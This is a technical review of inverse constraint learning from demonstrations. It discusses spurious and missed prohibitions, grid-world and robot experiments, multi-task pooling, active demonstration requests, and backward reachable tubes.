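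For soft constraints, the error rate depends on how large a mistake must be to count. Glazier and colleagues counted a constraint as spurious only when its estimated probability exceeded the true value by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.2, their method almost never produced a spurious constraint, even from small sets of demonstrations. But they chose that margin because it gave the lowest error rate, and widening the margin can only reduce the count.

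### Precision and recall on a grid

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* reports both spurious and missed prohibitions. In its tests, one group of simulated experts preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, while both had to avoid water. The method received 20 unlabelled demonstrations, ten from each group, and had to infer both preferences and the shared constraint. The results below are averages over 50 sets of demonstrations.

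| Measure | Assuming one group | Assuming two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of learned prohibitions that are true | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Recall: share of true prohibitions found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| False-positive rate: share of permitted cells forbidden | 2.2% | 2.1% |

About 13% of the learned prohibitions were spurious, even though the false-positive rate was only 2.1%, because permitted cells greatly outnumber forbidden ones. Together with the reported squared error, the rates imply that one cell in nine was truly forbidden, or four cells on the six-by-six grid shown in the paper. On that grid, the method that assumed two groups would have added an average of 0.66 spurious prohibitions and missed 0.18 true ones. Its spurious prohibitions appeared in cells that neither group of experts had visited.

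The paper also compares the method with two older ones on a five-by-five grid, using the mean squared error between the true and learned constraints. The error was 0.027 for the new method, 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for ICRL. If one cell in nine was forbidden there too, a learner that forbade nothing would have had an error of only 0.11. In that case, both older methods must have substantially penalized permitted cells. But both assume a single known reward, so the experts' different tastes may have caused some of these methods' errors.

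The learner adds a prohibition only if it improves the fit by more than a threshold, as in Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm. Among thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2, the highest gave the lowest false-positive rate. This is almost inevitable because, in the single-reward version of the model, a threshold of 2 means the learner forbids a cell only if more than 86% of expected trajectories cross it. The sweep does not include recall, so it does not show how many true prohibitions the higher thresholds missed.

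The false-positive rate rose only slightly as the grid grew from 25 to 100 cells, with 20 demonstrations at each size. But if the share of forbidden cells stayed the same, the number of permitted cells quadrupled, so even a constant rate would mean four times as many spurious prohibitions.

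## When undemonstrated behaviour should not be presumed safe

Anwar and colleagues describe Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm as a search for the smallest number of constraints that best explain the expert. The case for preferring that answer rests on four premises:

1. The expert comes close to maximizing the known reward.
2. If the expert passes up an option that pays better, the option is probably forbidden.
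3. If the expert passes up an option that pays worse, that is no evidence either way.
4. Where there is no evidence of a prohibition, the learner should permit.

If the expert is not maximizing the known reward, the learner infers constraints that do not exist. It can also miss real constraints if it permits everything it has no evidence about.

### Experts who do not maximize the known reward

Suppose the lower of the two bridges charges a toll that the learner's reward function leaves out. That function assigns 10 to the lower bridge and 9 to the upper one, but a toll of 5 makes the lower bridge worth only 5 to the expert. With β at 1, the expert would cross the upper bridge ten times in a row 83% of the time, even if neither bridge were forbidden. Under the learner's reward function, that probability is two in a million, so the learner forbids the lower bridge.

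A penalty on prohibitions gives little protection against this mistake. Ten crossings provide 13.1 nats of support for the prohibition, which would outweigh even a prior belief that only one pair in a thousand is forbidden. More data makes the problem worse, since ten more crossings would double the support.

An expert can also overlook an option. In one test in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, because people take "goal" to mean "end". The robot considers other routes too, so it can misinterpret the person's choice. That work is about learning rewards, but a constraint learner could make the same mistake and forbid a better route that the person never considered.

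*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) warns of a similar problem for robots that follow a known controller unless safety requires otherwise. If the expert departs from the controller for reasons other than safety, the learner forbids safe states that the controller would have visited. This may have happened when Zhang and colleagues recovered a position limit for Ant that forbade 0.95 units of free space. They link the error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions relatively poorly.

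One reply is to give the expert some slack. If a demonstration takes 100 seconds and the expert may be up to 25% slower than the optimum, only routes that take less than 80 seconds must break a rule. Chou and colleagues used a graded version for people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated any path whose cost was below 90% of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe, with the probability falling steadily to zero at 100%. As they expected, the resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments. Slack also prevents the learner from detecting real rules that worsen the expert's performance by less than the slack allows.

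The other rule from Chou and colleagues is more cautious and forbids only what every constraint consistent with the demonstrations forbids. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) proves that such prohibitions are correct if the demonstrations are locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. The guarantee is hard to extend to demonstrations that aren't locally optimal, because nobody knows in general how a demonstration's extra cost relates to its violation of the optimality conditions.

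Kim and colleagues show that the premise is unnecessary if the aim is only to match the expert on the same task. They prove that a policy trained on the learned constraint can earn at least as much as the expert while breaking the true constraint hardly more often, even if the expert is suboptimal. The proof requires the true constraint to be among the candidates. When they added random noise to the actions of an expert controlling a simulated ant, the method did not recover the exact constraint, but its policy earned more than the expert and was just as safe. That result does not protect the next task, where a spurious prohibition may block the only good route. (Experts who break the rules cause the opposite error, as the benchmark tests with violating demonstrations showed.)

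### What a better option proves

If the expert is perfect, any route with a higher reward than the expert's must break the constraint somewhere, but the comparison has to include later rewards. A driver who skips a fuel stop gains five minutes now and may lose an hour when the tank runs dry. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the value of the best permitted continuation to the reward of each 24-step stretch. In the theorem, that value is minus infinity if no permitted continuation exists, so the stretch never counts as better.

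In practice, they estimate the value of the continuation from the expert's returns and do not expect the theorem's assumptions to hold exactly. The estimate could be badly wrong in states the expert never reaches. If a car is still on the road but going too fast for the next bend, its state might get an ordinary value, and the method would then label the stretch as a violation before one had occurred. It is debatable whether this label would be a mistake, since the car can no longer stay on the road.

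### A cliff to the south

In the grid below, a robot delivers goods from a depot, D, on an east–west road. The robot loses 1 point per move, and crosses mark a cliff. Every demonstrated errand goes north to the farm, F.

```
.   .   F   .   .
.   .   .   .   .
=   =   D   =   =
.   X   X   X   .
.   .   V   .   .
```

A perfect expert drives straight up to the farm whether or not there is a cliff to the south, so even a thousand demonstrations are as probable with the cliff as without it. The demonstrations therefore give no evidence about whether the cliff exists. Any positive penalty on prohibitions then leads the learner to permit all three cliff cells. As long as the errands go north, this does no harm, and the learned policy gets perfect scores for both safety and reward.

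Then someone orders a delivery to the village, V. Under the learned constraint, the best route is two moves straight south, over the cliff. The best safe route goes around either end of the cliff and takes six moves. The learned constraint fits the demonstrations, but it gives the planner no way to distinguish a cell that the expert showed to be safe from one that the learner permitted by default.

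Forbidding all undemonstrated behaviour would prevent the fall, but it would also prevent the delivery, because the safe route around the cliff is undemonstrated too. The cost rule derived earlier would do the same if a fall were bad enough, since it would treat the cliff and that route alike.

A single southern demonstration would help much more. Suppose the expert drives around the western end, taking six moves:

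- The two-move route has only one cell between the depot and the village, so the middle cliff cell must be forbidden.
- A four-move route one column to the west crosses only one cell that the expert has not just visited. This must be the western cliff cell, and it must be forbidden too.
- A four-move route one column to the east crosses three unvisited cells. At least one must be forbidden, but the demonstration does not show which.

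The least restrictive constraint would now be a good guide, except for the tie in the east. But the demonstration helps only if it comes before the robot's first trip south.

### A learner that permits only what it has seen

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presumes that a policy is unsafe unless the demonstrations show otherwise. It describes each demonstrated policy by its average features and permits only policies whose averages are a mixture of these. Suppose one safe driving policy averages 2 hard stops and 10 lane changes per trip, and another averages 6 and 4. A policy that averages 4 and 7 must also be safe, because its cost is halfway between two costs that are within the limit.

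They prove that this is the largest set a learner can guarantee to be safe. Any policy outside it breaks some constraint that fits all the demonstrations. The method also works without knowing the reward, so a hidden toll does not invalidate its safety guarantee. That guarantee requires the demonstrations to be safe, but not optimal.

If the features record visits to each cell, no mixture of northern trips goes south, so the robot avoids the cliff but cannot serve the village. With coarser features, such as distance and speed, a drive over the cliff might have the same feature values as a mixture of northern trips. The guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the features capture everything that makes a policy unsafe.

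Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only replay the expert's behaviour and may do extremely badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues answer that diverse demonstrations shrink the loss. If new rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, and both are linear in the features, the expected loss falls to zero as optimal demonstrations accumulate. But if the true safe set has 100 corners, the bound requires about 15,000 demonstrations to guarantee a 95% chance of no loss.

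High confidence levels and SafeQIL are softer versions of this default. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, SafeQIL is also meant to help an agent in a state that is probably unsafe find actions that lead back to safety.

### Demonstrations from several tasks

Kim and colleagues treat the solution that forbids everything the expert did not do as a result of having too few tasks. If the learner's policy includes some randomness, it occasionally visits every reachable state, so forbidding every state the expert did not visit separates the learner's behaviour from the expert's most sharply.

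Their remedy is to pool demonstrations of tasks that have different rewards but share the same constraint. Their algorithm includes a regularizer, but almost any strongly convex function will do, and it need not favour permissive constraints. The method runs the usual alternating loop with one policy per task and a single shared constraint. It allows only constraints under which every expert stays within a budget of zero, and it compares policies with experts on average over all the tasks. If one expert crosses a cell, this is therefore evidence that the cell is permitted in every task.

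They tested this on a simulated ant in a maze where the robot could pass through the walls at a cost. Ten tasks led from the left side to different cells in the rightmost column. Their published maps divide the maze into 100 cells, of which 36 are wall. Comparing the maps cell by cell gives these errors:

| How they learned the constraint | Free cells forbidden | Wall cells missed |
|---|---|---|
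| From one task | 15 | 0 |
| From each task separately, then averaged | 16 | 0 |
| From each task separately, then forbidding whatever any of the ten forbids | 33 | 0 |
| From all ten tasks together | 0 | 0 |

The spurious walls in the single-task map would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Combining ten constraints that had already been learned did not help, because each learner had treated the other experts' routes as unvisited. This is strong evidence for pooling the data, although the maps cover only one maze and the number of blocked tasks depends on the cut-off that Kim and colleagues chose.

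Additional tasks can also reveal missed prohibitions, since each new goal makes different shortcuts attractive. On the cliff road, this works only if one of the tasks involves travelling south. Kim and colleagues prove that the learned constraint will be nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks, but only on average and only if the new tasks come from the same distribution. The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error requires four times as many tasks.

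If one errand in a thousand requires driving south, there is an 82% chance that none of 200 demonstrated errands will include one. The robot would then drive off the cliff about once per thousand errands, which might still satisfy the guarantee because it covers only the average.

### Asking for the missing demonstration

A learner that knows where it is uncertain can ask for a demonstration there instead of waiting for one. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, model the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. Each round has four steps:

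1. Fit the model to the points where the demonstrations press against the constraint.
2. Draw several plausible constraints from the model, and find the most uncertain point on the boundary of each.
3. Choose a start and a goal so that the expert's shortest safe path is likely to touch the boundary near that point.
4. Add the expert's demonstration to the data.

They compared this method with asking for demonstrations at random, and checked the learned constraints at 2,500 points for a simulated unicycle and at 27,000 for a simulated quadcopter. Their accuracy figures correspond to these numbers of misclassified points:

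| Test | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 1 | 53 |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 0 | 22 |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 11 | 127 |
| Quadcopter | about 219 | about 1,558 |

The maps show fewer false prohibitions and fewer missed ones, and most of the improvement is near the edges of obstacles. Qiu and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm with seven joints and again found that it produced better maps, but did not report accuracy figures for the arm.

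In the cliff road example, a learner that keeps several plausible constraints should request a demonstration of a trip south, because those constraints disagree most where there is no data. A learner that keeps only the least restrictive constraint could not do this, because it would mark the south as permitted without recording that no demonstration had gone there.

The method needs a known model of the robot's motion and an expert who is available to answer. Its requests can also be risky, because in most searches it accepts a start or goal with only an estimated 55% chance of being safe, and in one search it accepts 30%. An expert who knows the constraint can refuse a dangerous request, but a system that carries out requests automatically would need another safeguard.

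### What identifiability implies for transfer

A constraint is identifiable if enough demonstrations of the right kind would determine it. Kim and colleagues prove that a constraint can be identified, up to scale, from as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs. The constraint must restrict every expert, and no expert's pattern of visits may be a mixture of the others'. A nine-by-nine grid with eight moves per cell would need 648 experts.

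The proof also requires each expert to visit every reachable pair at least occasionally. No expert who obeys a hard constraint does this, so the result is relevant mainly to soft constraints. Kim and colleagues call their conditions strong and argue that full identification is unnecessary, because a reward usually leads the learner to only part of the state space. This argument works well for a fixed set of tasks, but a new reward can lead the learner elsewhere, as in the village example.

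Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem of learning an unknown reward under known constraints. They prove that a learned reward reliably transfers to slightly different dynamics and arbitrary new limits only if the demonstrations identify it up to a constant, which is harder when a constraint is active.

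In one example, an expert chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and may take the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, this slightly random expert would take it 88% of the time. With the limit, any advantage above about 1.1 produces the same 75%. A learner that ignored the limit would therefore conclude that the advantage was about 1.1. If it then used that reward to look for constraints, it would find none, because the expert's behaviour would already match what the reward predicts. This is a danger for ICRL methods that estimate the reward first, and a good reason to estimate it from unconstrained behaviour.

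Imperfect experts make transfer even less reliable. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a reward learned from approximately optimal experts performs very badly in a new environment, although demonstrations from exactly optimal experts would have identified the true reward.

Some learned constraints do transfer. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), a robot learned to carry a bar-shaped object safely on a tray and then did the same with a T-shaped one. Another constraint, which kept a robot at a distance from a wall, still worked when the wall changed. A constraint based on distance from a wall still applies when the wall moves, unlike one based on map coordinates. If the delivery robot's inputs included the slope of the ground, a detour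 around a ditch in the north could teach it to avoid the cliff in the south.

### States that are already doomed

A truck travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. At 40 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything, but the driver can no longer prevent a crash. If the true constraint is only "do not hit the wall", forbidding this state looks spurious.

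*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) explains why learning a constraint that forbids more than the wall may not be an error. Control engineers call the wall the failure set. The backward reachable tube includes the failure set and every state from which the worst possible disturbances would make hitting the wall unavoidable. No safe driver enters the tube, so forbidding all of it leaves the same best policies as forbidding the wall alone. With only safe demonstrations, a learner therefore cannot tell the two constraints apart.

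The definitions of "least restrictive" also give different answers. Forbidding only the wall is less restrictive by the number of forbidden pairs, while forbidding the doomed states as well permits just as many complete safe trajectories. Forbidding those states lets a robot that checks only its next step brake in time, but a benchmark that compares the learned constraint with the wall would count each of them as an error.

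Qadri and colleagues also prove that an ideal learner would recover exactly the tube if the expert is random enough to visit every state outside it. The learner scores each state by comparing its own visits with the expert's, and the score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. The learner therefore forbids every undemonstrated state, and it recovers the tube only because the expert has visited every other state. On the cliff road, the same learner would forbid the whole south, so the theorem does not justify forbidding undemonstrated states by default when demonstrations are sparse.

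In experiments by Qadri and colleagues, a simulated car avoided a circular obstacle on about 200 combinations of start and goal. One version of the car could change its speed and direction about twice as fast as the other. The learned constraints resembled the tubes calculated from the known obstacle. The sluggish car's tube was larger, while the agile car's nearly matched the obstacle itself, which may be why earlier experiments with agile robots seemed to recover obstacles.

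Yang and Sibai used this to train a safety filter, which overrides a controller only when its next action would be unsafe. Across four simulated tasks, filters trained on labels from the learned constraint performed about as well as those trained on the true labels.

The tube depends on the machine, so transferring it to another machine can prohibit behaviour that is safe for the new one. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from the same speed. Under the truck's constraint, it would have to keep twice that distance.

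Qadri and colleagues say that transferring a constraint from a moderately agile machine, such as a car, to a sluggish one, such as a truck, also causes excess caution. Their assumptions seem to rule this out. Every state that is doomed for the car is also doomed for the truck, so a truck that avoids its own doomed states already avoids the car's. The inherited constraint therefore adds no unnecessary caution, provided that the truck plans far enough ahead to stay out of the forbidden states.

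To recover the obstacle itself, they suggest learning a constraint on several machines and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. For the truck and the car, this would still forbid the last 25 metres before the wall at 20 metres per second. It would also keep any spurious prohibition that the machines share, such as one against crossing a safe field that none of their drivers had a reason to cross.
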